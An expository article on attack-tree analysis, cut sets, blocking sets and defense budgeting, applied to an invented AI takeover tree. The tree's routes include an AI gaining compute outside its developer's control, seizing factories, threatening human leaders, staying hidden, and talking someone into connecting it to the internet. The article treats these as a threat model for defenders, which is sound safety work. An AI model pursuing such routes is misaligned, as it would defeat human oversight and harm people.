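# Choosing what to defend in an AI takeover tree: minimal cut sets, defense budgets and security games

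## Attack trees and the question of where to defend

An attack tree is a diagram that repeatedly breaks an attacker's goal into sub-goals, until it reaches actions simple enough for an analyst to judge one at a time. Computer-security engineers have used attack trees since the 1990s to decide which weaknesses to fix first. Attack trees can also describe an AI takeover, a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems seize control of the world from humans. Some sub-goals in a takeover would require several steps to all succeed, while others would leave the AI a choice of methods. Governments and AI developers have limited resources, so they must choose which parts of the tree to defend. Most of the formal tools for making that choice come from reliability engineering, computer security and game theory.

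### How an attack tree works

The root of the tree is the attacker's goal. The leaves, or basic steps, are the nodes the analyst does not break down any further. Every node in between is either an OR node, where the attacker needs any one of its children, or an AND node, where the attacker needs all of them.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), the article that security engineers usually cite for the method, draws a tree for opening a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Learning the combination is also an OR node, because the burglar can find it written down or get it from the owner. Eavesdropping, one way to get it from the owner, is an AND node, because the burglar has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

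The analyst then marks each leaf "possible" or "impossible" and works upward. An OR node is possible if any child is possible, and an AND node is possible only if every child is. In Schneier's made-up example, only two attacks are possible, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner, so the owner should worry about those two.

A successful attack is a set of basic steps that together reach the root, and some of these sets include unnecessary steps. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a thief who wants someone's PIN. The thief can steal the victim's notebook (n) or attack the encryption, which works only if the thief intercepts transactions (t) and the system uses a weak form of the RSA cipher (p). With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the tree is n ∨ (t ∧ p). The sets {n} and {t, p} are minimal attacks because each fails if any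 element is removed. The set {n, t, p} also yields the PIN but is not minimal, since the notebook alone is enough. A defender can ignore non-minimal attacks because stopping every minimal attack stops them too.

### From failing missiles to attacked computers

Engineers used trees like this to analyze accidents before anyone used them to analyze attacks. Ericson (1999) credits the fault tree to H. Watson of Bell Labs, who worked with A. Mearns around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the Air Force's Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* gives the year as 1962. Boeing later used fault trees to analyze the whole missile, and then its own aircraft.

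The root of a fault tree is an accident, and its leaves are things like broken parts and human mistakes. It uses the same AND and OR gates as an attack tree. Boeing told its engineers to use OR if an event would by itself cause the next higher event, and otherwise to work out what is necessary and sufficient and use AND. In one of its examples, an airliner veers off the runway after a failed antiskid unit, a slippery surface and a severe crosswind coincide. According to *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), fault trees and attack trees differ mainly in their leaves, with failures in the first and attack steps in the second.

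According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a survey by Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), Weiss brought the idea into security in 1991 under the name "threat logic trees". They trace the name "attack trees" to a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues, though it also appears in a patent that Schneier filed in December 1996, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (Schneier, 1998). The patent already lists allocating a security budget as one use of a tree.

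Parts fail by chance, so every child of an OR node in a fault tree adds to the danger, whereas an attacker chooses which child to pursue. Oliveira and colleagues note that when analysts compute the highest probability of a successful attack, they usually give an OR node the value of its best child, because they assume the attacker will take the most promising option. Under that assumption, work on the second-best option doesn't help the defender until someone has dealt with the best one.

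### Two asymmetries

The attacker has the easier job at an OR node, needing only one route while the defender has to close all of them. At an AND node, the attacker has to get through every stage, so the defender has to close only one.

Security engineers know the first of these as the Defender's Dilemma. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, thought his colleagues had discussed it for years while missing the reverse problem, which the intruder faces. An intruder leaves many traces, and the defender needs to notice only one to start responding. The intruder has to suppress them all to stay hidden, so staying hidden is an AND node for the intruder. This advantage for the defender is limited, because the response may fail, and Bejtlich concedes that security teams often lack the access needed to see the traces.

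*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of Lockheed Martin, bases a defense doctrine on AND nodes. It divides a computer intrusion into seven phases, the "kill chain": reconnaissance, building the weapon, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing a backdoor, setting up remote control, and acting on the objective. The intruder must complete all seven, so blocking any one defeats the attempt. The paper concludes that even well-funded, patient intruders have "no inherent advantage over defenders".

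Their own material qualifies that conclusion. The three delivery methods that Lockheed Martin's team saw most often between 2004 and 2010 were email attachments, websites and USB drives. Delivery is therefore a required stage with at least three routes through it, and a filter on web traffic does nothing about a USB drive. A countermeasure breaks the chain if it closes the whole phase or is on the route the intruder picked. In the campaign Hutchins and colleagues use as an illustration, the defenders blocked delivery in December. By March the intruder had changed both the weapon and the delivery infrastructure, and the December defenses no longer worked, but a countermeasure at a different phase still stopped the attempt.

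So the defender needs to know both whether a stage is required and how many routes go through it (its width), because stopping an attack at that stage means defending every route.

### An example tree

The following tree is an invented example, small enough to work through by hand, and is not a forecast of how a takeover would go. The root, takeover, is an AND node with three children, stages A, B and C, so a takeover requires all three.

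| Stage | What the AI has to achieve | Routes | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Obtain computing power outside the developer's control | a1: open accounts with cloud providers; a2: break into other people's computers; a3: pay people to set up machines | 3 |
| B | Gain physical production capacity | b: take control of existing factories | 1 |
| C | Prevent an organized human response | c1: threaten the people who would lead it; c2: stay hidden until it is too late | 2 |

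Most of the entries are adapted from a list of possible takeover methods in *Why an AI takeover could be very likely*, an article by PauseAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The widths are made up for the example. B has a single route because the example needs a narrow stage, although PauseAI lists robots as well as factories. Every leaf is an action by the AI that somebody could in principle prevent. Many real trees are less tidy. Oliveira and colleagues found one that mixed events and conditions with objects such as "Workstation", so a defender can't tell what stopping that step would mean.

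In symbols, takeover = (a1 ∨ a2 ∨ a3) ∧ b ∧ (c1 ∨ c2). A minimal attack takes one route through each stage, which gives 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 of them:

- {a1, b, c1} and {a1, b, c2}
- {a2, b, c1} and {a2, b, c2}
- {a3, b, c1} and {a3, b, c2}

Of the 64 possible combinations of the six basic steps, 21 achieve takeover. Six of these are the minimal cut sets, and each of the other 15 adds one or more unnecessary steps to a minimal cut set.

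Closing a1 stops two of the six minimal attacks, closing c1 stops three, and closing b stops all six because every one includes b. The blocking sets are the smallest sets of steps whose closure stops every attack. They are easy to see in a tree this small, but finding them in a larger tree requires a method.

### The argument from one undefended route

A common argument holds that defense against a sufficiently capable attacker is close to hopeless, because the attacker needs only one route that the defender has missed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* makes the general case for computer security: an attacker has to find one working path, and a defender has to block every path to every objective. (The same paper expects the balance to shift toward defenders as they add security boundaries and use AI to remove vulnerabilities.)

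In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala stresses that things could go wrong in many ways, any one of which could lead to disaster. PauseAI adds that a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in virtually every domain, would probably find its way around a safeguard such as a kill switch. If its developers kept it off the internet, it might talk someone into connecting it.

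The argument is correct for an OR node. In stage A of the example tree, a defender who closes a1 and a2 achieves nothing if a3 stays open, and a superintelligence might well find an a4. But the argument doesn't cover AND nodes. An AI that finds an unguarded way through A still needs b, and it still needs c1 or c2. "One undefended route is enough" is true of the whole tree only if "route" means a complete minimal attack, undefended at every step. A defender can block such an attack by closing any one of its steps, and in the example, closing b blocks all six minimal attacks.

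People who find the argument persuasive have two good replies. One is that the real tree has an OR node at the top, so B is not required because some fast plan, perhaps built around a single devastating weapon, avoids it. The other is that B is required, but b stands for hundreds of factories, each a separate way in. Either reply might be right, but both are claims about the shape of the tree, and neither follows from the premise that the attacker needs only one route. They need evidence about factories, weapons and human institutions, of the kind that people building published takeover models have tried to assemble.

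PauseAI's account contains more AND conditions than its conclusion suggests. It counts a takeover as successful only when the AI controls virtually every aspect of the world, which is a demanding goal. One method it lists is to help robotics companies build robots and then take over those robots once they are ready, which fails if either step fails.

The point about an AI talking someone into giving it an internet connection is a different kind of objection. Even if the defender found the right step and closed it, the step may not stay closed.

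### What a defender can spend, and what the spending buys

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recommends fault trees to NASA's managers partly as a guide to dividing resources among safety upgrades, with the Space Shuttle as its example. The budget there is mostly money, but a defender against an AI takeover would need at least money, time and political effort. Money pays for guards, audits and better software. Time runs out if AI capabilities grow faster than the defenses. Political effort covers the attention of legislators, the patience of allies, and the public's willingness to put up with restrictions. None of these resources converts into another at a fixed rate. Identity checks on cloud accounts, which would hinder a1, take mainly money, while a rule that binds every factory owner in every country would use up political effort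 that money can hardly replace. The calculations that follow from the example tree simplify this by using a single number for what each defense requires.

Defenses also differ in their effect. Some close a step, so that the attacker cannot take it. Others leave it open but raise the resources it requires or lower its chance of success. Hutchins and colleagues sort countermeasures in roughly this way, using a list of verbs from American military doctrine. Patching a flaw "denies" its exploitation, though it leaves unknown flaws open. A feature that interferes with malicious code once it starts to run only "disrupts" the exploitation.

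Closing a step changes its leaf from "possible" to "impossible", and the AND and OR nodes then determine whether the whole attack is still possible. If a defense only raises the attacker's cost, the defender has to compare costs instead. An OR node costs the attacker as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node costs the sum of its children. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment was a $20,000 bribe to the person who knew the combination. Suppose the owner pays that person better, and the necessary bribe rises to $80,000. The burglar then switches to threats, which cost $60,000, so the safe is only $40,000 harder to open and a third of the $60,000 increase is wasted.

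The same thing happens in the example tree. Suppose every step costs the attacker 10 units, so the cheapest takeover costs 30. Raising the cost of b to 20 brings that total to 40, but raising only a1 to 20 leaves it at 30 because the attacker can still use a2 or a3 for 10. The defender would have to raise all three to bring the total to 40 this way.

Closing B, the narrow required stage, takes one closure, and closing C takes two. That makes B the better place to spend only if closing b costs less than closing c1 and c2 together, and only if someone can close b at all. If the best available defense just halves the chance that b succeeds, all six attacks remain open, and some of the budget might do more good in A or C. An AI that can see where the defender has concentrated may also look for a plan that goes around B, or put most of its effort into breaking through B. The defender has to decide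 whether to concentrate on the required stages, starting with the narrowest, or to spread the budget over the many alternative routes.

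## Finding the sets of defenses that block every route

Fault-tree analysts and graph theorists use "cut set" for opposite things. In a fault tree, a minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the accident but would not if any one were missing. Its counterpart in an attack tree is a minimal attack, such as {a1, b, c1} in the example tree. In graph theory, a cut is a set of connections whose removal separates a starting point from a destination, so this kind of cut helps the defender.

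Security writers use "cut set" both for a set of steps that completes an attack and for a set of steps that stops every attack if all of them are blocked. *A Heuristic Approach to Network Hardening Using Attack Graphs* (Islam, 2009) uses the second meaning when it describes the smallest set of attacker actions that a defender must disable as "essentially the concept of a cut set in graph theory". A reliability engineer would call this a path set. *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems* (Vatn, 2011) defines a path set as a set of basic events whose joint non-occurrence ensures that the accident does not happen. Fault-tree software uses the first meaning, so someone who asks it for the minimal cut sets of a takeover tree will get a list of attacks. The terms "minimal attack" and "blocking set" avoid the confusion.

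### From minimal attacks to blocking sets

Closing any one step of a minimal attack stops that attack, so stopping the takeover requires closing at least one step from every minimal attack. Mathematicians call a set of steps that does this a hitting set. The blocking sets are the hitting sets that would miss at least one attack if any step were removed.

In the example tree, {b} hits all six minimal attacks. So does {c1, c2}, because every attack uses c1 or c2, and so does {a1, a2, a3}. The set {a1, c1} fails because it misses the attack {a2, b, c2}. Every blocking set must contain {b}, {c1, c2} or {a1, a2, a3}. If a defender closes none of these three sets in full, then b, at least one of the a's and at least one of the c's remain open, and those steps make a complete attack.

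A defender can also get the blocking sets without listing the attacks. Vatn gives the theorem: change every AND to OR and every OR to AND, replace each basic event by its non-occurrence, and the minimal cut sets of the new tree are the minimal path sets of the old one. The theorem holds because the attacker fails at an OR node only if every child fails, and fails at an AND node if any child does. The new tree, called the dual, is in effect an attack tree for the defender, with "takeover blocked" at its root. For the example tree it is

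blocked = (close a1 ∧ close a2 ∧ close a3) ∨ close b ∨ (close c1 ∧ close c2),

which gives {a1, a2, a3}, {b} and {c1, c2} directly. Vatn applies the theorem to a safety barrier that fails through {B5, B6}, {B5, B7} or {B5, B2}. The dual gives two path sets, {B5} and {B6, B7, B2}.

The list of minimal attacks and the list of minimal blocking sets can differ greatly in length. If a takeover needs ten stages and each stage has its own five routes, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 minimal attacks but only ten blocking sets, each with five steps. If the AI instead has ten separate plans with five steps each, there are ten minimal attacks and 9,765,625 blocking sets, each with ten steps, one from every plan. The defender is worse off in the second tree, even though its list of attacks is shorter, because the defender has to block ten steps rather than five. A long list of possible attacks is therefore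 weak evidence that defense is hard.

### Expanding a tree from the top

For larger trees, analysts need a procedure that a computer can follow. The best-known is MOCUS, the "method of obtaining cut sets". Fussell and Vesely proposed it in 1972, according to PTC's *Qualitative Analysis*, a help page for reliability software. MOCUS starts with a list containing only the root and replaces each node with its children. An AND node makes a list longer, and an OR node splits a list into several, as PTC's *MOCUS* explains. The procedure runs as follows on the example tree.

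1. Start with one list, {takeover}.
2. Takeover is an AND node, so the list becomes {A, B, C}.
3. A is an OR node, so the list splits into {a1, B, C}, {a2, B, C} and {a3, B, C}.
4. B has a single route, so b replaces B in all three lists.
5. C is an OR node, so each list splits in two, which gives the six minimal attacks.

The last operation deletes any list that contains all of another list. No list needs deleting here, because no step occurs twice in the tree. Running the same procedure on the dual tree gives the three blocking sets.

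Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, work through a tree with repeated events. With their four components relabelled w, x, y and z, the system fails if x ∧ (w ∨ x ∨ y) ∧ (z ∨ (w ∧ y)). Expanding the brackets gives six combinations, some of which include the same event twice. Removing repeated events, duplicate combinations and supersets leaves only {x, z} and {w, x, y}. The blocking sets are {x}, {w, z} and {y, z}. The middle bracket is redundant because x alone satisfies it, so the system fails whenever the other two conditions hold.

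Lists of cut sets get long. Andrews and Lunt consider a moderate to large tree with 100,000 minimal cut sets. The standard exact formula for its failure probability includes a term for every pair of cut sets (about 5 billion), every triple (about 170 trillion), and so on. Engineers often shorten the list by dropping cut sets with many events, since many parts rarely fail at once by chance. That shortcut is unsafe in an attack tree because an attacker carries out steps on purpose, so a ten-step plan can't be dismissed as if it required ten independent accidents.

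### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram avoids writing out the list. It is a flowchart that asks about one basic step at a time, with two possible endings, takeover or blocked. To build one, the analyst picks a step x and splits the formula f into the case where x succeeds and the case where it fails:

f = (x ∧ f with x true) ∨ (¬x ∧ f with x false).

The analyst then splits each half on the next step and merges any branches that leave the same question. For the example tree, with the steps in the order b, a1, a2, a3, c1, c2, the result has six decision nodes.

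| Step | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| b | go to a1 | blocked |
| a1 | go to c1 | go to a2 |
| a2 | go to c1 | go to a3 |
| a3 | go to c1 | blocked |
| c1 | takeover | go to c2 |
| c2 | takeover | blocked |

All three a's lead to the same node, c1, because once any one of them has succeeded, it no longer matters which.

Six paths through the diagram end in takeover, and the successful steps along each path form a minimal attack. Five paths end in "blocked", and the failed steps along them are {b}, {a1, a2, a3}, {c1, c2}, {a1, c1, c2} and {a1, a2, c1, c2}. The last two contain {c1, c2}, so they aren't minimal, and deleting them leaves the three blocking sets. The diagram also gives the exact probability of takeover in a single pass from the bottom. If every step is attempted and each independently has an even chance of success, that probability is 21/64, or about 33%.

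The size of the diagram depends on the order of the steps. If the analyst mixes the stages together, in the order a1, c1, a2, c2, a3, b, the diagram needs nine decision nodes, because its nodes must record progress on A and C at the same time. A bad order can make the diagram for a large tree exponentially big, and finding the best order is a hard computational problem. In practice, decision diagrams are still usually faster than expanding lists.

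### The cheapest block

The defender wants the cheapest blocking set, which may not be the smallest. If no step occurs twice and each defense closes exactly one step, a simple rule finds it. The price of blocking a basic step is the price of its defense. Blocking an OR node costs the sum over its children, because all of them must be blocked. Blocking an AND node costs as much as its cheapest child. (This is the reverse of the rule for the attacker's costs.)

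Suppose it costs 2 units to close each of the a's, 5 to close b, 1 to close c1 and 2 to close c2.

| Stage | Width | Price of blocking the stage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| B | 1 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The root is an AND node, so blocking every route through any one stage blocks the takeover. The cheapest way to do this is to close c1 and c2, which costs 3 units. Stage B has only one route, but closing it costs more than closing both routes through C. Choosing the stage with the fewest routes is reliable only when every route costs about the same to close. B would become the best choice if closing b cost less than 3 units, or if C turned out to have further routes that cost more than 2 units in total to close.

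Closing only c1 would use 1 unit of the budget, but the AI could still use c2. If every open route works, a budget of 2 units therefore gives no more protection than a budget of 0.

The calculation visits each node once, so even a tree with thousands of nodes takes little time. Kordy and colleagues report that most analyses of attack trees take time proportional to the number of nodes. They add that this no longer holds when a node has several parents, and that the time could in theory become exponential.

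### When one defense closes several steps

One defense can hinder several steps. Checks on payments, for example, could hinder both opening cloud accounts (a1) and paying people to set up machines (a3). A step can also occur in several places in a tree, as breaking into computers would if the AI used them both for computing power and for hiding. In either case, adding up prices at an OR node can count the same defense twice.

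A small example comes from a patent by Albanese, Jajodia and Noel (2015), *Methods and systems for determining hardening strategies*. An attacker can reach the goal by either of two exploits, each of which needs two conditions. Action A1 disables a condition of the first exploit and action A3 disables a condition of the second, at a cost of 10 each. Action A2 disables one condition of each exploit and costs 18. The node-by-node rule selects the cheapest action for each exploit separately, which gives A1 and A3 for a total of 20. A2 alone would stop both exploits for 18, but the rule discards it at each exploit before comparing defenses for the two together.

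In general, the defender faces the minimum hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest or cheapest group of elements that includes at least one from each set in a given collection. Its yes-or-no form, which asks whether some hitting set has at most K elements, is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Such a method could also be used to solve every other problem in the class NP in polynomial time.

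The problem is computationally hard in the worst case. A hand-drawn takeover tree with 20 basic steps has only about a million combinations of steps to close, so an analyst could test them all. The difficulty matters more for computer networks, where software generates the attacks automatically and finds far more of them.

### Attack graphs

Network researchers usually work with attack graphs, which show how an intruder can move from one state of a network to another. Each edge is a single action, such as exploiting a flaw in a program, and each path from the initial state to the goal is an attack. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002), Jha, Sheyner and Wing generated these graphs with a model checker, a program that searches a formal model of a system for violations of a stated property. They proved that the graph contains every attack possible in the model, but it can't include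 exploits that the model leaves out.

Their first example had two target computers behind a firewall, an intrusion detector and four kinds of exploit. The intruder wanted full control of the computer that ran a database. With one exploit removed, an overflow in the remote-login program sshd, the intruder could still take control of that computer but could no longer avoid detection. The intruder needed all three of the other exploits, so removing any one of them would have protected the computer. In a tree, each would be a required step of width one. The researchers then added two computers, four more kinds of exploit, new vulnerabilities and flexible firewall settings. The graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges, too many for anyone to find the blocking sets by eye.

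Jha and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of exploits to remove is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, although a graph can be exponentially smaller than the list of attacks it represents. Checking whether a given set of defenses blocks every attack is much easier. It only requires deleting the edges those defenses remove and testing whether the intruder can still reach the goal, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

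Jha and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm for finding a small set. Each round removes the exploit that occurs in the most remaining attacks, and the algorithm stops when no attack is left. If no exploit occurs in more than d attacks, the greedy set is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times as large as the smallest one. This factor grows slowly, from 2.45 when d is 6 to about 7.5 when d is 1,000. The algorithm uses the number of attacks each exploit occurs in, and they show that a computer can count these quickly if the graph has no cycles and no attack uses the same exploit twice. Sheyner and Wing's *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* later described a toolkit that uses the same reduction and textbook approximation algorithms.

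On the example tree, this algorithm chooses b because it occurs in all six attacks. That gives the smallest blocking set, but it costs 5 units. A standard variant divides each price by the number of remaining attacks that the closure would stop. Per attack, c1 costs 1/3 of a unit, c2 costs 2/3, b costs 5/6 and each of the a's costs 1, so the variant closes c1 first. Three attacks remain, and c2 is now the cheapest at 2/3 per attack, against 5/3 for b. The variant ends with {c1, c2}, which costs 3 units and is the cheapest blocking set for this tree.

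### Steps that nobody can close directly

A blocking set is useful only if the defender can close the steps in it. In *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*, Noel, Jajodia and colleagues therefore looked for sets of initial network conditions to change, such as which services a computer runs. Islam explains that this was an improvement because many exploits are consequences of earlier exploits, and an administrator can prevent these only by removing their causes.

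Albanese and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of three computers, one of which belongs to the attacker. The three attack paths they list all end with the same exploit, a buffer overflow on the target. It looks like an ideal place to defend. But in their model the exploit requires only that the attacker already has a user account on the target, and the attacker gets that from earlier steps. The administrator has to work further back, with three available actions:

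- Stopping the file-transfer service on the target costs 20 and disables two initial conditions.
- Blocking all traffic from the attacker's computer costs 10 and disables three.
- Stopping the remote-login service on the other computer costs 15 and disables one.

The smallest sufficient set has two conditions, and disabling them means stopping the file-transfer service, at a cost of 20. Disabling a larger set of three conditions costs only 10, because one action disables all three. Jha and colleagues first choose the smallest set of exploits and then look for measures that cover it, so their method can miss a low-cost measure with wide coverage.

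The same question applies to b in the example tree, "Take control of existing factories". Factory owners might be able to prevent this directly, with locks and manual overrides. Or it might follow automatically from earlier successes, for example if owners have already handed their operations to the AI. In that case a price of 5 for closing b is meaningless, and the defender must look for the steps that led to it.

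Albanese, Jajodia and Noel (2012), in *Time-efficient and cost-effective network hardening using attack graphs*, argue that exact methods do not scale to large networks and that pricing each defense separately is unrealistic, since patching many systems may cost nearly as much as patching one. Their algorithm works from the initial conditions toward the goal and keeps the k cheapest strategies at every node. In the A1, A2, A3 example, setting k = 1 leads to the same mistake as before and a cost of 20, while setting k = 2 keeps A2 and lowers the cost to 18. A larger k takes more time but brings the result closer to the optimum. Islam's heuristics also give up some optimality for speed, and in her simulations on random attack graphs they found reasonably cheap solutions in much less time than the exact method.

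### When the budget is too small for a complete block

All of these methods assume that the defender can afford a blocking set. In *Optimal Security Hardening Using Multi-objective Optimization on Attack Tree Models of Networks*, Dewri, Poolsappasit and colleagues (2007) considered an administrator who may not be able to afford one. Their hypothetical network consists of two servers that face the internet, a terminal, and a data server, which is the target. It has six attack scenarios. The administrator can choose any combination of 19 controls, which gives 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possibilities. They gave each combination a cost and a score for residual damage, which includes damage done on the way to the data server.

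They first combined cost and damage into one weighted sum. The results were very sensitive to the weights, and equal weights did not give a balanced solution. They then used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and selects good candidates, to find combinations where no other combination improves on one measure without doing worse on the other. A current computer could evaluate all 524,288 combinations. A later study, *Identifying Vulnerabilities and Hardening Attack Graphs for Networked Systems*, develops algorithms with provable guarantees for the same kind of model.

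Every optimal combination of controls that Dewri and colleagues found, except using none, performed worse if a single control failed. Minimal blocking sets always have this weakness because, by definition, removing any one element lets an attack through. Dewri and colleagues therefore searched again for combinations whose residual damage stays the same after any one control fails.

| Cost | Residual damage | Where the controls are |
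|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.8 | none |
| 4 | 49.5 | one on the terminal, one on a server facing the internet |
| 8 | 22.8 | two on the data server |
| 12 | 13.5 | two on the data server, one on the terminal, one on a server facing the internet |
| 21 | 10.5 | two on the data server, four on the servers facing the internet |
| 26 | 0 | six on the servers facing the internet |

Every attack on the data server has to exploit LICQ, a messaging program that runs on it. The administrator can both disable and patch LICQ on the server for 8 units, which protects it even if one of the two controls fails. Closing every way into the network with the same protection against failure costs 26 units, but also prevents the damage an intruder does before reaching the data server. Dewri and colleagues preferred a combination costing 12 units, which doubles the defense of the LICQ step and adds a little on the routes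 leading to it. The costs and damage scores come from a made-up network, so the ratio between 8 and 26 doesn't apply more widely.

In the example tree, the defender must block every minimal attack in at least two places to withstand the failure of any single closure. The smallest budget that achieves this is 8 units, which closes b, c1 and c2 and so combines the two blocking sets that need the least budget. Adding backup raises the required budget from 3 units to 8 and makes stage B worth defending after all.

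### Ranking steps one at a time

Reliability engineers often rank the basic events by importance instead of searching for a best set. Reliabilityweb's *Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analysis Based on Method of Cut Sets* describes several of the measures they use, including Birnbaum and Fussell–Vesely importance. Both apply to an attack tree once the analyst has given every step a probability.

A step's Birnbaum importance is the probability of takeover if the step is certain to succeed, minus the probability of takeover if the step is closed. Its Fussell–Vesely importance is the probability that, given a takeover, at least one minimal attack containing the step succeeded. Andrews and Lunt also explain a structural measure that needs no probabilities. It counts each component's "critical states", the combinations of the other components' states in which that component decides whether the system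 fails. For each step in the example tree, there are 32 combinations of the other five. Step b is decisive in 21 of them, c1 in seven and a1 in three. Dividing these counts by 32 gives each step's Birnbaum importance when every step has an even chance of succeeding.

The table shows both measures when the AI attempts every step and the steps succeed independently. By symmetry, c2 has the same values as c1, and a2 and a3 have the same values as a1.

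| Chance that each step succeeds | Birnbaum: a1 | c1 | b | Fussell–Vesely: a1 | c1 | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both rankings become poor guides against a very capable attacker. In the bottom row, c1 and c2 each have a Birnbaum importance of zero, because closing either one leaves the other, which always works. A defender who follows this ranking spends 5 to close b and never considers closing c1 and c2 together for 3. The Fussell–Vesely ranking gives no guidance, because every step belongs to some successful attack and therefore scores 1.

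Both measures assume that the rest of the tree stays the same when one step changes. This works for an engineer choosing which pump to improve, because improving one pump doesn't make the others more likely to fail. But an attacker can respond to a defense by switching routes. Suppose the AI can try only one route per stage, with a 90% chance of success through c1 and 30% through c2. It uses c1, so c2 has no importance. Once the defender closes c1, the AI moves to c2, which is now the only step in the stage worth closing. Recalculating the ranking after every purchase helps here, but it doesn't help when two routes are equally good, because closing either one has no value until the other is closed too.

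Comparing whole blocking sets avoids this problem. The set {c1, c2} costs 3, {b} costs 5 and {a1, a2, a3} costs 6. But this comparison still treats the attacker's options as fixed. Dewri, Ray and colleagues warn in a later paper, *Optimal Security Hardening on Attack Tree Models of Networks*, that attackers keep exploring alternatives after the controls are in place, "very often rendering the optimality of the controls invalid". Attackers may find flaws in the defenses themselves, or settle for damage other than the breach the defender was trying to prevent. Dewri and colleagues model this as an arms race in which populations of attack and defense strategies evolve against each other, and they look for defenses that remain effective when the attacker adapts.

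## Choosing countermeasures in an attack-defense tree

The blocking sets of the example tree work only if a closed step stays closed. But an attacker may target the defense itself, for instance by bribing a guard. Attack-defense trees include such moves by giving the defender nodes too. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) sets out the general form, and later researchers have used it to build methods for choosing defenses within a budget.

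### Countermeasures and counterattacks

Every node in an attack-defense tree belongs to either the attacker or the defender. A node may have children of its own type, joined by AND or OR as in an ordinary attack tree. It may also have one child of the opposite type, which works against it. A defense node attached to an attack node is a countermeasure, and an attack node attached to a defense node is a counterattack. The two can alternate to any depth. If a node can be countered in several ways, the analyst joins them by OR under its one opposite-type child.

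Kordy and colleagues give the example of a data center that hires a security guard to prevent break-ins. An intruder can bribe the guard, steal the guard's keys, or overpower the guard, which takes both weapons and greater numbers. Video cameras with remote surveillance counter all three. A node with an opposing node attached achieves its goal when x ∧ ¬y holds, where x means its own actions succeed and y means the opposing node succeeds. The guard therefore protects the data center unless an intruder defeats the guard, and the cameras prevent that.

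As in an ordinary attack tree, the analyst calculates costs from the leaves up. Suppose an attack needs two steps that cost 5 and 7, and the defender has a countermeasure that the attacker can disable for 6. The minimum cost of a successful attack is 5 + 7 + 6 = 18. If the attacker had no way to disable the countermeasure, the cost would be infinite, meaning the attack is impossible.

That result assumes the defender has deployed every countermeasure in the tree. A defender who can afford only some of them needs to know which ones to buy.

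### An integer program for a fixed budget

In *How well can I secure my system?*, Kordy and Wideł (2017) express the choice of countermeasures as an integer linear program. Such a program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of whole-number variables, subject to linear inequalities, and standard software can solve it.

In one example, an attacker, Eve, wants the password to Bob's Windows account. She can guess it, or steal the file of scrambled passwords and run a cracking program on it. Bob can choose a very strong password, which defeats the cracking program, or he can encrypt his disk so that Eve can't get the file. If he unlocks the disk with a second password, Eve can eavesdrop on him as he types it, unless security training has taught him to prevent that. If he unlocks it with a key file, Eve can steal the disk that holds the file.

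The method first extracts Eve's attack strategies from the tree, each a minimal set of actions that succeeds against some choice of defenses. Eve has five strategies. She can guess, or she can steal and crack the file, either alone or combined with eavesdropping, stealing the key disk, or both. The method then lists the minimal sets of defenses that defeat each strategy. For example, encryption with a password defeats plain theft of the file, but Bob must add the training to defeat theft combined with eavesdropping.

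The program has three kinds of variable, each equal to 0 or 1:

- xₖ is 1 if the defender buys defense k.
- fⱼ is 1 if the defender lacks at least one defense from set j.
- zᵢ is 1 if attack strategy i still works.

The constants come from the extracted lists: yₖⱼ is 1 if set j contains defense k, and Pᵢⱼ is 1 if set j defeats attack i. With p defenses and a budget of B, the program minimizes Σᵢ zᵢ, the number of attacks that still work, subject to these constraints:

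1. Σₖ costₖ xₖ ≤ B
2. (1/p) Σₖ yₖⱼ(1 − xₖ) ≤ fⱼ ≤ Σₖ yₖⱼ(1 − xₖ), for every set j
3. 1 − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ(1 − fⱼ) ≤ zᵢ ≤ (Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ fⱼ) / (Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ), for every attack i

The sum in constraint 2 counts the defenses missing from set j. If none is missing, both bounds are 0, so fⱼ is 0. If any is missing, the lower bound is above 0, so fⱼ must be 1. Constraint 3 works the same way for attacks. If every set that could defeat attack i is incomplete, the lower bound is 1, so zᵢ must be 1 and the attack succeeds. If at least one set is complete, the upper bound is below 1, so zᵢ must be 0.

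Bob has 50 minutes. Learning to set a strong enough password takes 60 minutes, learning to encrypt with a password takes 20, learning to encrypt with a key file takes 30, and the training takes 25. His best choice is encryption with a password plus the training, which Kordy and Wideł report "prevents all four attack strategies". If the training took 45 minutes, that combination would take 65 minutes, which is more than he has. His best choice would then be to learn both kinds of encryption, which stops three of the four strategies.

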